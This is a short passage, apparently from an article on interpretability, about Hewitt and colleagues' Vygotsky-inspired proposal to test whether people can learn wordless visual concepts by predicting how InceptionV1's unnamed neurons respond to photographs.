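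Hewitt and colleagues make the question more practical by borrowing an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, that learners can do some things with help that they cannot do alone. InceptionV1's unnamed neurons would be a good place to look for concepts that people could learn with help. Researchers could show people photographs that make one of these neurons fire strongly, weakly or not at all, then ask them to predict its response to new ones. If people learned to do this well but could not say what they were looking for, they would have learned a visual concept from the network that they had no words for.
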